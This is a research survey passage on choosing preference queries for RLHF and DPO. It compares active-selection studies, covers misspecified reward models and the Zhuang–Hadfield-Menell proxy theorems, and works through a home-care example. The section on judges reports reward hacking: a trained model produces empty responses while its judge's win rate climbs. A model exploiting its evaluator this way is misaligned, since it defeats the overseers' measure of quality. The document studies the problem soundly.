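Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used fewer than 20,000 labels to match a standard method that used 200,000. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026) found in *ActiveDPO* that selection beat random choice. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) needed only one-sixth of the data, but the rule they tested that was closest to information gain did worse than random selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from selection.

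| Study | How it chose pairs | Main baseline | Model trained | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Largest variance in predicted choice | Offline training on random pairs | 9 billion parameters | A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro | A tenth of the labels, partly thanks to online updating |
| Lin and colleagues | Gradients unlike those of earlier pairs | Random pairs | 2 to 7 billion | Two small reward models | Higher reward from the same number of labels |
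| Melikidze and colleagues | Nine rules, including widest uncertainty and largest quality gap | Random pairs | 8 billion | Qwen3 235B, a language model | One-sixth of the data with the largest gap; worse than random with the widest uncertainty |
| Oh and colleagues | Most varied prompts, then largest reward difference | Random pairs | 1.7 to 7 billion | Three reward models and three versions of GPT-5 | No consistent gain |

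All but the first study use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats the language model itself as a reward model, with

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, π₀(y | x) is the same probability before DPO began, and β is a constant. A response has a high reward if training has made it more likely. DPO adjusts the model until these rewards fit the answers under the Bradley-Terry model.

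### How much of the tenfold saving comes from selection

Asghari and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the system selected the pair whose predicted choice probability varied most across 100 small networks, an approximation to information gain. A simulator, which was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback, then provided the preference between the two responses. The win rate was the simulator's average probability of preferring the trained model's response to the original model's on 1,000 new prompts.

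The researchers plotted the win rates of four methods against the number of labels:

- Offline RLHF asks only about responses written by the original model, then trains the reward model and finally the language model.
- Periodic RLHF repeats this process after every 25,600 labels, using new responses from the latest language model.
- Online RLHF updates both models after every 64 labels. It asks about two of the 16 responses, chosen at random.
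- Information-directed exploration works like online RLHF but asks about the pair with the largest variance.

The gap between the last two curves shows the effect of selection, because both methods choose from 16 responses by the current model and update it in the same way. Their reward models have different final layers, but the larger layers did not help the other methods. The tenfold figure compares information-directed exploration with offline RLHF. The other methods also did much better than offline RLHF, so selection accounts for only part of that difference. The researchers call the gains from online learning and from selection "enormous" but give a number only for the total.

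Online updating helps because it keeps the questions relevant as the language model improves. Labels on the original model's responses provide little information about the better responses it later learns to write. The online methods also have advantages unrelated to the questions. They train the language model on the responses with the highest and lowest estimated rewards, whereas the offline method uses random pairs. They also train it on an extra unlabelled batch of prompts at every step, and they add a small positive constant to each training signal. Without that constant, the win rate eventually collapsed.

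Selection alone could cut the number of labels tenfold only if the chosen pairs were ten times as informative as random ones. Some random pairs do carry almost no information. For a prompt to classify a comment as positive or negative, the pair with the smallest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the largest was "positive" and "Neutral." If half of all random pairs consisted of nearly identical responses, avoiding them would halve the number of labels. A saving of that size is plausible, and Asghari and colleagues put the gains in earlier studies of active methods at two to five times.

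#### The thousandfold projection

The paper also projects that a million labels would achieve as much as a billion with offline RLHF, a thousandfold saving. Nobody has run either experiment. The researchers fitted each method's win rate after n labels with the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b),

where a and b are constants. Under this formula, the gap between the win rate and 100 percent shrinks by the same factor each time the number of labels doubles. The experiments had 200,000 training prompts with one label each, so the offline curve extends 5,000 times beyond the data.

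The saving grows from 10 times at 20,000 labels to 1,000 times at a million only if the exponent b is about 2.2 times as large for information-directed exploration as for offline RLHF. If b were only 1.8 times as large, the saving at a million labels would be about 230 times. The projection also assumes that both win rates keep approaching 100 percent, but either could level off earlier. The projected thousandfold saving is therefore much weaker evidence than the tenfold saving.

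### What the negative result tested

Oh and colleagues compared selection with random choice directly. They trained both versions with online DPO, using the same prompts, number of labels and amount of training, so the random-choice baseline also learned from fresh responses. Their comparison therefore isolates the effect of selection better than the one behind the tenfold figure, but their selection rule was not information gain.

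The selection rule follows earlier work by Muldrew and colleagues. It first keeps the prompts for which the language model's responses have the highest entropy, estimated as the average of −log π(y | x) over several responses. It then chooses the pairs with the largest difference in DPO reward.

Neither step measures uncertainty about what the annotator prefers. A prompt such as "write a poem" has high entropy because many different responses are possible, even if the system can predict exactly which poems the annotator likes. The entropy estimate also sums over the words in a response, so it favours prompts that call for long responses.

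The second step does nearly the opposite of selecting by information gain, because it prioritizes questions whose answers the model already predicts with confidence. This can still be useful when a confident prediction is wrong, because the answer then corrects a large mistake.

#### Results across models and judges

The experiments covered four small language models and three sets of 10,000 examples, which tested harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following. Oh and colleagues report average win rates for 27 combinations of model, dataset and judge, mostly from three runs each. Random selection had the higher average in 17 and the active rule in 10. With Qwen2.5-7B, the largest model, random selection was ahead by four to seven percentage points under all three GPT-5 judges.

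The active rule sometimes prevented a collapse in the model's general abilities. When Gemma-2B learned harmlessness from a reward model called Beaver, its average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with random selection but did not fall with the active rule. The standard deviation across the three random-selection runs was 15.9 points, about what we would see if one run lost 28 points and the others almost none. With another reward model, DeBERTa, the average drop was 12.4 points with random selection and 0.4 with the active rule.

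This protection was not reliable. On the instruction-following data, the active rule had a collapse with Llama-3.2-3B, and both methods had large average drops with two other models. With only three runs per combination, it is hard to say how much the rule reduces the risk.

A full cycle of generating responses, choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds with the active rule and 9 seconds with random selection, a twentyfold difference. The extra three minutes per cycle on one GPU would be worthwhile if the active rule saved skilled annotators much work, but it saved them none here.

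Lin and colleagues tested a similar rule, with broadly consistent results. It did well with Gemma-2B but worse than random selection with Llama-2-7B. They suggest that the rule helps early on, when a large predicted difference is often wrong, and that later the predictions are mostly right, so the answers only confirm them. The evidence that this rule fails is therefore fairly good, but we can infer little from it about rules that do seek information.

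### A criterion based on gradients

The rule that Lin and colleagues propose is closer to information gain. For each pair, they compute how a small change in each of the language model's weights would change the reward difference. These numbers form a vector g, the difference between the gradients of the two rewards. The system chooses the pair with the largest

√(gᵀV⁻¹g),

where V is the sum of ggᵀ over the pairs chosen so far. The score is high when a pair would move the weights in directions that earlier pairs did not cover. V also grows as the system adds pairs to a batch, which discourages near-copies.

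With a linear reward function, the gradient of an outcome's reward is its feature vector, so g is the difference between the two outcomes' feature vectors. The score is then proportional to the standard deviation of the reward difference under a simple approximation to the posterior. It omits the factor p̄(1 − p̄), so it does not favor near-ties. One advantage over methods with frozen features is that the gradients come from weights throughout the language model.

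A full gradient has as many entries as the model has weights. The method therefore takes the gradient over only a small set of added weights, 1 or 2 percent of the total, and randomly compresses it to 8,192 numbers. It also scales every gradient to the same length, because longer responses tend to have smaller gradients and the rule would otherwise favour short ones. The score's theoretical guarantee applies to very wide, fully connected networks. One step of the argument remains unproved for transformers, the type of network that language models use.

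The experiments tested three language models on two tasks: summarizing Reddit posts and writing long answers to questions. In each round, the current model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the system chose 50 of these 3,000 pairs. The gradient rule led to higher average rewards than random selection and two other active rules for every combination of model and task. Its lead in win rate was less consistent and appeared mainly in the last few rounds.

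With Llama-2-7B on the Reddit summaries, the methods ended with similar results. Lin and colleagues say that selection methods tend to differ less on larger models, but models of two to seven billion parameters provide only weak evidence for this.

### Informative questions and useful training examples

Selection by information gain can also fail when the system estimates the gain well, because an informative question is not necessarily a good training example. Melikidze and colleagues provide the best evidence of this.

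Thirty language models, ranging from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each responded to about 60,000 prompts. An ensemble of 20 small networks estimated the quality of each response and the uncertainty of that estimate. A selection rule then chose two responses to each prompt for a large language model, Qwen3 235B, to judge. The researchers used each finished dataset to train a new reward model and, separately, to train an eight-billion-parameter language model with DPO.

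The table shows six of the nine rules. The quality gap is the difference between the judge's average scores for the chosen and the rejected response, on a scale from 1 to 5. The last two columns give the improvement over the starting model, in percentage points.

| Rule | Quality gap | Language model, four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 1.0 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
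| InfoMax: most uncertain choice probability | 0.5 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling: two responses that may be the best | 0.3 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| DRTS: one that may be the best and one that may be the worst | 2.8 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB: largest plausible quality gap | 2.6 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| DeltaQwen: always the same large and small model | 1.6 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

InfoMax is the closest of these rules to information gain. The reward model trained on its pairs was 1.9 points better than the one trained on random pairs, just short of the 2 points that the researchers count as significant. But the language model improved only about a third as much as it did with random pairs.

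DPO makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. When one response is much better, the model learns to write like it, but when the two are almost equally good, the model mostly learns their incidental differences. Double Thompson sampling shows that finding good responses is not enough. Its preferred responses scored 4.9 on average, but its rejected ones scored 4.6, and it also did worse than random selection. Dwaracherla and colleagues had found that the same rule clearly beat random selection, but they never trained the language model.

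DeltaQwen always pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and assumes that the larger model's response is better. It uses no annotators, so it receives no information about anyone's preferences. Yet this rule improved the language model the most, while the reward model trained on the same pairs was by far the worst in the table. The language model apparently needed good examples to score well on these benchmarks and had little to learn about what the judge wanted.

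#### The one-sixth figure

Language models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by DRTS or DeltaUCB, at most one-sixth of the data, did better than models trained on 60,000 random pairs. The reduction in data was much smaller for reward models, which needed 40,000 selected pairs to match the results of training on the full dataset.

One of the four benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2, contributes most of the average improvement. Excluding it reduces the advantage of DRTS, which still improved the language model by 8.3 points, compared with 3.6 for random selection.

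The advantage for reward models is less certain. The researchers tried 12 settings for each active rule and kept the one with the best benchmark score. Even if the 12 runs differed only by chance, the best would average 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. In a separate check with five random seeds, reward models improved by an average of 27.7 points with DRTS, 28.2 with DeltaUCB and 27.8 with random selection. Those runs may have used settings tuned for the language model, so the comparison is not exact. In the same check, language models improved by 10 to 11 points with the two active rules, more than twice as much as with random pairs.

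The small networks were also built on Skywork, a reward model that other developers had trained on preference data. The one-sixth figure does not count the comparisons used to train Skywork. A project learning unfamiliar preferences might have no such reward model to start from, in which case it could not predict quality gaps as well.

### Why a large gap helped in one study and not another

DeltaUCB and the rule that Oh and colleagues tested both select comparisons with a large predicted difference in reward. DeltaUCB was among the best rules in its study, but the other rule did not beat random selection. The most likely explanation is that the two systems chose from very different candidates.

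Melikidze and colleagues used responses from models that differed a thousandfold in size, so large gaps in quality were common and a trained reward model could find them. In the online experiments, all the candidates came from the same small language model and probably differed much less in quality. The system scored them with the language model's own DPO reward, which carries little information about quality early in training. A large predicted gap was then often an error or the result of incidental wording.

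When Melikidze and colleagues restricted the pool to the 15 largest models, DRTS did substantially worse. With only ten models, the five largest and the five smallest, it did almost as well as with all 30. The number of candidates therefore mattered less than how much they differed.

Oh and colleagues suggest a different explanation for their result, which is that responses from the current model are already so informative that a random pair is nearly as good as a chosen one. The sentiment example from Asghari and colleagues counts against this as a general claim, because two of one model's 16 responses can give exactly the same answer. Random pairs of one-word answers often will not differ in ways that matter to the annotator. The claim may still be true of some prompts, such as requests for poems, because two random poems will almost always differ in ways that matter.

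The source of the candidates may also explain why selecting comparisons for information worked for Asghari and colleagues but not for Melikidze and colleagues. In Melikidze and colleagues' 30-model pool, InfoMax mostly chose responses from small, older models because their quality was erratic and hard to predict. The preferred responses in its comparisons scored 3.7 on average, against 4.5 for random selection. Dwaracherla and colleagues suspected a similar problem when their infomax rule fell behind. When a single model writes all the candidates and keeps improving, bad responses become rarer, and what the system learns is more likely to concern responses the model might give.

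Better uncertainty estimates are another possible explanation. Asghari and colleagues used 100 networks and kept updating the features those networks took as input, while Melikidze and colleagues used 20 networks on frozen features. Neither paper reports whether its networks disagreed most about the pairs they got most wrong. Gleave and Irving's ensemble largely failed that test in 2022. The two studies also differ in many other ways, so their results cannot show how much the estimates mattered.

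The size of the model being trained doesn't explain the differences in results either. Asghari and colleagues report large gains for the largest of the four models, the nine-billion-parameter Gemma. Oh and colleagues think that strong pretraining leaves little for selection to improve, which would fit the earlier calculation that a good prior reduces the number of bits needed. But in Asghari and colleagues' experiments, the win rate of offline RLHF was still rising with more labels, so pretraining had not already taught the model everything that the simulator rewarded.

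### What the judges reward

In all four studies, a program answered the preference comparisons. In three of them, the same program also provided the win rate or reward used to score the language model, so a model can score well by exploiting the program's errors.

Win rate can rise even as a model's responses become useless. In one run that Oh and colleagues report, with Gemma-2B and Beaver, the average response shrank from 206 characters to 4 within 300 training steps. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate had risen above 70 percent, presumably because an empty response contains nothing harmful. Judged by win rate, a selection rule that reached this point sooner would look more efficient.

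*ActiveDPO* used the same DeBERTa reward model to answer queries and to score the results on its question-answering task. Oh and colleagues found that training against this model on harmlessness prompts could produce win rates above 90 percent while benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 points. Training against it on helpfulness prompts, which are more like question answering, did not cause this drop. The higher rewards in *ActiveDPO* may well reflect better answers, but a test of general abilities would have made that clearer.

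The simulator built on Gemini 1.5 Pro is much larger than the model it trained, and Asghari and colleagues argue that this makes its choices more like those of people, who are also more complex than the language model. A larger simulator is probably harder to exploit. But this one still chooses exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes and has one fixed reward function, so the experiment shows how quickly the system can learn to produce responses that this simulator prefers. People might give noisier answers and disagree with each other, in which case the system would learn less from both selected and random questions.

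Melikidze and colleagues avoided some of this circularity by testing on separate benchmarks for mathematics, instruction following, general chat and avoiding common misconceptions. But these benchmarks mostly measure ability. A model could learn a lot about one person's tastes from the selected comparisons without scoring higher in mathematics, so the poor result for InfoMax does not rule out that information gain would help a model learn what a particular person wants.

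### Human answers and larger models

The closest evidence with human answers comes from two studies of reward models for Reddit summaries. Gleave and Irving found no significant benefit from selection, while Melo and colleagues found that it saved a third of the labels. That is much less than a tenfold saving, but the comparison is indirect because neither study updated the language model that wrote the summaries.

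Using human labels would also change the trade-off between labeling and computing. Asghari and colleagues generate 32 responses for every label, 16 to choose the question from and 16 for the extra training batch, so 20,000 labels require 640,000 responses. Generating that many is wasteful if another program supplies the labels cheaply. If each label takes an expert several minutes, even halving the number of labels could easily justify the extra computing.

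Oh and colleagues don't settle whether selection beats random choice for models of 70 billion parameters or more. Stronger pretraining might reduce the benefit of selection further, but they note that larger models could also respond to training in ways that are hard to predict from small ones. A larger model might also represent more of the attributes people care about, which could make selection by uncertainty more useful.

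## What the queries cannot reveal: missing attributes and wrong models of the person

A system can ask unlimited questions and still fail to learn something people care about. This happens when the reward model has no parameter for an attribute, or when no candidate pair varies it. It also happens when the system makes wrong assumptions about how people answer. More answers may then only make it more certain of a wrong reward function.

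### Two ways to learn nothing about an attribute

With linear rewards, an attribute that has the same value for both outcomes in every pair has no effect on the answers. They are equally probable whatever its weight w_k is. Suppose also that the prior treats w_k as independent of the other weights. Bayes' rule then gives

P(w_k, other weights | answers) ∝ P(w_k) × P(other weights) × P(answers | other weights).

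The factor P(w_k) has not changed, so the posterior for w_k is the same as the prior, however many answers the system collects. Every available question has zero information gain about this weight, whichever selection rule the system uses.

If the prior links the weights, answers about one attribute also give some information about another. For example, people who care about honesty may also tend to care about keeping secrets. If the two weights have bell-shaped priors with a correlation of 0.5, learning the honesty weight exactly gives 0.21 bits about the secrecy weight and reduces its standard deviation by only 13 percent, and further questions about honesty add nothing.

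The posterior can show that the attribute's weight is still as uncertain as it was at the start, but only if the reward model has a parameter for the attribute. Without one, nothing in the posterior shows that anything is missing. If the attribute then does vary between pairs, its effect on the answers looks like noise or like the effect of another feature that tends to vary with it.

### Ten hours of a carer's time

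Suppose a home-care service can give a client up to ten hours of a carer's time each week, split into a hours of housework and b hours of company. The client's true utility is √a + √b. The service learns what the client wants by asking them to compare weekly plans, but every plan it shows divides the time equally, so a = b.

On these plans, the client's utility equals 2√a. A service that records only housework can therefore learn the reward 2√a, which predicts every answer as well as the true utility does, even if the client's answers are noisy. The client currently gets four hours of each. The table shows what happens as the service changes the plan to increase the learned reward.

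| Housework (a) | Company (b) | Learned reward | Client's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.90 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 5.66 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 6.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 6.32 | 3.16 |

The client benefits at first because the service is using two spare hours. After that, each extra hour of housework takes away an hour of company. The plan with the highest learned reward leaves the client worse off than the original plan. The best plan, with five hours each of housework and company, has a utility of 4.47.

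If the reward model had included both features, any weights that add up to 2 would have fitted the answers equally well. A prior that treats housework and company alike would have given them equal weights on average, which would have led to the best plan. The lack of variation in the questions is most harmful when the reward model, or its prior, also leaves company out.

A few questions about unequal plans would have exposed the error. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this client would choose four hours of each over eight hours of housework alone 76 percent of the time, but the learned reward predicts 16 percent. Five such answers would typically favour the true utility over 2√a by almost 90 to 1, whereas even a million answers about equal plans would not favour either.

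### When leaving out an attribute is costly

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse a robot whose objective, or proxy, includes only some of the attributes a person cares about. They assume that the person's utility and the proxy are continuous and always increase with the attributes they include. They also assume that each attribute has a lowest possible value and that raising any attribute uses limited resources, so once these run out, raising one attribute means lowering another.

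Their first theorem shows that if the robot fully optimises the proxy and settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. The carer's client therefore ends up with no company.

The theorem does not show that the final state is bad. If the client valued every hour equally, with utility a + b, ten hours of housework would be as good as any other plan. Fully optimising 2√a would also help a client who started with two hours of each, raising utility from 2.83 to 3.16.

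A second theorem gives two conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any chosen level. First, the set of feasible states with at least a given utility must be compact, which loosely means that changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns help to satisfy this condition, as when the first hours of company matter more than later ones. Second, the lowest value of an omitted attribute must be bad enough. In the carer example, company cannot fall below zero hours, so the client's loss is limited.

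These theorems are about an objective given to a robot, but a reward function learned from too narrow a set of comparisons can be the same kind of proxy. Something similar happened when Oh and colleagues trained a small language model to be harmless and all its sampled responses became empty. The theorems give less reason to worry about attributes that do not compete with the rewarded ones, or about systems that stop well short of full optimisation. The usual penalty for drifting from the original language model is one way to limit optimisation.

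### Growing confidence in a wrong reward

Bayesian updating concentrates the posterior on whichever reward functions in the model fit best, even if none of them is right. Suppose the home-care service assumes a reward of w√a and asks the client 1,000 times to choose between plans with one hour of each activity and plans with four hours of each. Its posterior for w then lies mostly within about 0.1 of 2, so it calculates that it has almost nothing left to learn.

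The service would now estimate an information gain of about 0.0006 bits from comparing the balanced plan with eight hours of housework. The answer would actually provide an average of 1.3 bits of evidence for the true utility over the learned reward. The 1-bit ceiling does not apply to this figure, because an answer can provide any amount of evidence against a confident wrong prediction. If the service selected questions by information gain, it would avoid this one, and if it also stopped when no question seemed worth asking, it would end the conversation.

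*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) points out the opposite error, in which a question looks highly informative under the assumed model but turns out not to be. The paper proposes choosing the question whose information gain is highest in the worst case, when the true model may differ from the assumed one by a limited amount. Without that limit, the worst case would be a model in which the answers are independent of everything the system is meant to learn, and no question would have any value. Someone therefore has to decide in advance how wrong the model might be.

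#### Why selection can do worse than random choice

MacKay's warning about assuming that the truth is among the hypotheses also applies when questions are random, but selecting questions can make the error larger. Suppose a system asks a person to rate a car's speed, and the true ratings follow the curve x², where x runs from 0 to 1. The system assumes a straight line with constant noise, so the most informative speeds to ask about are 0 and 1. With enough ratings, it learns the line through those two points, which has a mean squared error of 1/30 over all speeds. Ratings at random speeds would lead it to the line x − 1/6, which has an error of only 1/180. Selection therefore makes the error six times as large, and collecting more ratings the same way does not reduce that error.

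Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, divide such an error into parts. In this example, 1/180 is the error of the best possible line, and the other 5/180 is the difference between that line and the one the system learned. For more complicated models, the error also includes an interaction term, because the two kinds of error can reinforce or offset each other. Expected information gain does not account for this interaction or for how well the questions represent future cases. Tang and colleagues added terms for both, and their rule did better in experiments than choosing by informativeness alone.

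Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, tested the effect on choices about money gambles. In each of 1,000 simulations, a system asked 100 questions from a set of 200. Each question offered a choice between no change and a gamble that would either win one amount or lose another. The system assumed that people follow expected utility theory, which weights the value of each result by its probability.

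When the simulated people followed this theory, the model learned faster from queries chosen by information gain than from random ones, and both methods ended with nearly the best possible predictions. In another test, the simulated people followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better because it accounts for people distorting probabilities and weighing losses more heavily than gains. In this test, information gain ended with consistently worse predictions than random selection.

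Assuming noisier answers reduced the harm. In a simpler test, where the system fitted a straight line to a curve, a tenfold increase in the assumed noise almost eliminated the disadvantage. Sloman and colleagues then repeated the test with the noisier model but the original questions, and found nearly the same improvement. The benefit therefore came almost entirely from making less confident predictions rather than from asking different questions. But assuming more noise also slows learning when the model is right.

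### Systematic errors in the answers

Random mistakes average out over many answers, but systematic ones do not. Suppose a reader cannot check a response's facts and tends to choose whichever response sounds more confident. A reward function that favors confidence would explain these choices, but so would one that favors accuracy if the reader is misled by confidence. If both explanations predict the same answers to every available question, none of those questions can provide any information gain about which is right. Telling them apart requires another kind of evidence, such as comparisons by someone who has checked the facts.

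A small systematic error can have large effects once a system optimises the learned reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can earn a large reward M by reaching a terminal goal, and then spends a very long time in an ordinary state. An instrumental goal has no true reward and only helps the agent reach the terminal one. If a learned reward function gives the instrumental goal a reward of M/20, the best policy under that function is to stay there forever. People who compare short clips could cause this kind of error by favouring clips that end in a promising position.

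#### When the person changes or does not fit the model

In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated 50 people per test who departed from the usual assumptions in various ways. Each simulated person compared cases described by 3 to 15 features, and the system fitted a linear reward to between 5 and 50 answers. The table compares BALD, the information-gain method of Houlsby and colleagues, with random selection by accuracy on 1,000 new comparisons.

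| Simulated person | Information gain compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Uses features that the system lacks | Its advantage shrinks as more features are missing |
| Follows if-then rules | Slightly better with many features; similar or worse with few |
| Adopts entirely new weights partway through | Recovers with 5 features; similar or worse with 10 |
| Has fixed weights but answers noisily | Better, even with a lot of noise |
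| Draws new weights for every answer | About the same in nearly all cases |

Choosing questions by information gain worked well when the noise was roughly the kind the method assumes, but badly when preferences changed late and drastically, because the questions had been chosen to suit the person's earlier preferences. Keswani and colleagues stopped at 50 questions and expect the method to recover eventually with more, but few people would want to answer that many.

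Some evidence suggests that real people depart from the model in similar ways. Keswani and colleagues cite an earlier study, by several of the same researchers, in which participants chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, 60 times a day for ten days. For some repeated questions, 10 to 18 percent of the answers differed from the participant's usual choice. Many participants also gave the patients' features noticeably different weights on different days.

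Modelling how a person changes helps only if the model is roughly right. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) had a program infer rewards from the behaviour of simulated people who were still learning a task. The program initially gave the true reward a probability of 4 percent, and with some wrong models of how people learn, this probability hardly rose even after 181 demonstrations.

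### Several people treated as one

Drawing new weights for every answer is much like sending each question to a different annotator. If half the annotators always prefer the shorter response and half always prefer the longer one, a single reward function fits their combined answers perfectly by giving length a weight of zero. With more answers, the system assigns a higher probability to the conclusion that length doesn't matter, even though it matters to every annotator.

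Choosing pairs by information gain can waste more queries, because it tends to favour near-ties, and a pair that divides the annotators looks like one. The system may keep selecting pairs that test length, even though it can't learn from the answers why people disagree.

Sometimes no single reward function fits a group's preferences. Suppose a third of the annotators rank three responses A > B > C, another third rank them B > C > A, and the rest rank them C > A > B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A single reward function cannot reproduce this cycle, so the best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair.

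This cycle is easy to detect. After 100 answers about each pair, a result near 67 to 33 is more than three standard errors from the predicted even split. The disagreement about length doesn't show up in the combined answers, because they match the model's predictions exactly. To detect it, the system has to record who gave each answer and ask the same people more than once. Separate reward functions would then fit the data, though each would be based on fewer answers.

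### Checking whether any reward function fits

A system can compare its predictions with the person's answers and treat persistent errors as a sign that its model is wrong. How well this works depends on how often the options in a pair differ in the missing attribute. Suppose the model implies that 90 percent of predictions will be correct, but only 70 percent are correct for pairs that differ in the attribute. After about nine comparisons of such pairs, the gap equals two standard errors. If only one pair in a hundred differs in the attribute and the system cannot tell which, overall accuracy falls to 89.8 percent, and detecting that drop by the same standard takes about 90,000 comparisons.

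If no pair varies the attribute, as with the equal plans for the carer, the check detects no problem. It also works poorly when the system chooses all the questions, because selection by information gain can leave out questions that would contradict the model. Sloman and colleagues suggest including more exploratory questions. A modest share of random questions would also make the check less biased, but only within the range of the available pairs.

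A less demanding remedy is to give each answer less weight. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) replaces the likelihood in Bayes' rule with a loss function that can reduce the influence of suspicious data. In one simulation, a system measured signal strength at chosen points to locate two hidden objects. When some measurements were corrupted, ordinary information gain failed to find both objects, but the new method found them.

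Barlas and colleagues mainly use a loss that identifies measurements far from the expected value. A two-way answer has no such distance, so the simplest version for comparisons raises the answer's probability to a power below 1. With a power of one half, an answer that would normally multiply the odds by 9 multiplies them by only 3. This slows the growth of false confidence but does not add a missing attribute to the model.

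### Asking people to teach a feature

When a robot finds that its features cannot explain a person's correction, it can ask the person to show it what is missing. Bobu and Tomlin (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, propose that the person guide the robot from a state where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, the person could start with the robot's arm above the laptop and move the arm steadily away. The robot learns a new feature from these movements, adds it to the reward function and then learns its weight.

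This takes less data than learning a whole reward function from the robot's raw state, because the person concentrates on teaching the missing feature. Bobu and Tomlin report that it generalises better than a method that learns from demonstrations, both on a real robot arm and in a simulated study with users. A later version, in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), lets people teach features one at a time before the robot learns any reward.

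The approach depends on someone noticing that an attribute is missing. A correction can reveal an attribute that the robot's own questions would never have tested, but only after the robot has done something the person dislikes. The person must also be able to demonstrate the attribute from strong to weak. That is straightforward for distance from a laptop but harder for tact in a letter, which may be easier to describe in words.

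### Testing behaviour outside the usual range

A system can invent situations that its data doesn't contain, rather than wait for a correction. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, train a model of how the environment works and use it to generate trajectories for a person to judge. Some trajectories maximise disagreement between reward models, and others are unlike anything the person has already judged. The system also generates trajectories with the highest predicted reward, to find where the prediction is wrong, and trajectories with the lowest, to learn more about what is unsafe.

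Showing people the behaviour with the highest predicted reward would have helped the carer's client. The service would have proposed ten hours of housework and no company, and the client could have objected before the plan took effect.

In one experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It started near the goal and far from the trap in training, but near the trap in the test. Two baseline methods that asked only about behaviour in the training environment did not learn to recognise any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75 percent of the time. The method that asked about invented trajectories recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one.

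Reddy and colleagues designed this test so that ordinary training would miss the trap. Simulated users supplied the answers, labelling each step as good, unsafe or neutral rather than comparing outcomes. Unrealistic invented positions were essential for learning about the trap, but in a car-racing game the method worked best when it kept to feasible driving. Real people may find strange situations hard to judge.

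The generator must also be able to produce the missing variation. In another test, the training environment contained only the handwritten digits 5 to 9 and the test environment used 0 to 4, but the researchers had trained the image generator on all ten digits. If every plan a generator could produce divided the carer's time equally, generating more plans would not help. If the reward model still had no feature for company, the system could learn from the client's objection that its prediction was wrong, but not why.

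### Asking again as behaviour changes

Optimisation can create the variation that the original questions lacked. Once the service offers seven hours of housework and three of company, comparing this plan with the old one tests how the person weighs housework against company. This is another reason to keep collecting comparisons during training, besides the improvements that Christiano and colleagues and Asghari and colleagues found.

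Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in their model, regular updates to the robot's objective can prevent the losses. At each update, the person includes the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. When the service provides six hours of housework and four of company, another hour of company is worth more than another of housework, so the person would tell the service to increase company instead.

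The guarantee requires small changes between updates and a robot that never wastes resources. It also requires the person to know which attributes matter most at that moment, which is part of what the comparisons were supposed to reveal. If the robot might waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately, because it might destroy a lot of companionship to gain a little housework.

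Another remedy in the same model is to hold all the omitted attributes constant. If company stays at four hours, the service can raise housework only to six, which gives the client a utility of 4.45, almost the maximum. But it is hard to hold constant an attribute that nobody has identified. Penalizing a language model for drifting from its original version does this crudely, by discouraging most changes, including good ones.

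### Do large pretrained networks already have the features?

One reply to these concerns is that omitted features are mainly a problem for small models with hand-picked features. A large language model has learned from a huge range of text, so its internal features probably capture company, secrecy and most other things people discuss. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* offers some support for this, since one feature it found was active on privacy and respectful communication.

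If no training pair varies privacy, the comparisons provide no direct information about how much privacy matters, even if the network represents it perfectly. Pretraining could still help by linking attributes, so that learning to prefer considerate responses also increases the reward for discreet ones. As with the linked priors described earlier, this indirect learning is only as reliable as the link between the attributes.

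The method for estimating uncertainty can also cause query selection to overlook features that a network has. Zhou and Biyik's method, for example, varies the weights only along a fixed set of directions. If changing how the network rewards an attribute requires some other direction, all the sampled networks will treat that attribute alike, and the estimated information gain from testing it will be close to zero. Uncertainty methods that use only a network's last layers have a similar limitation.

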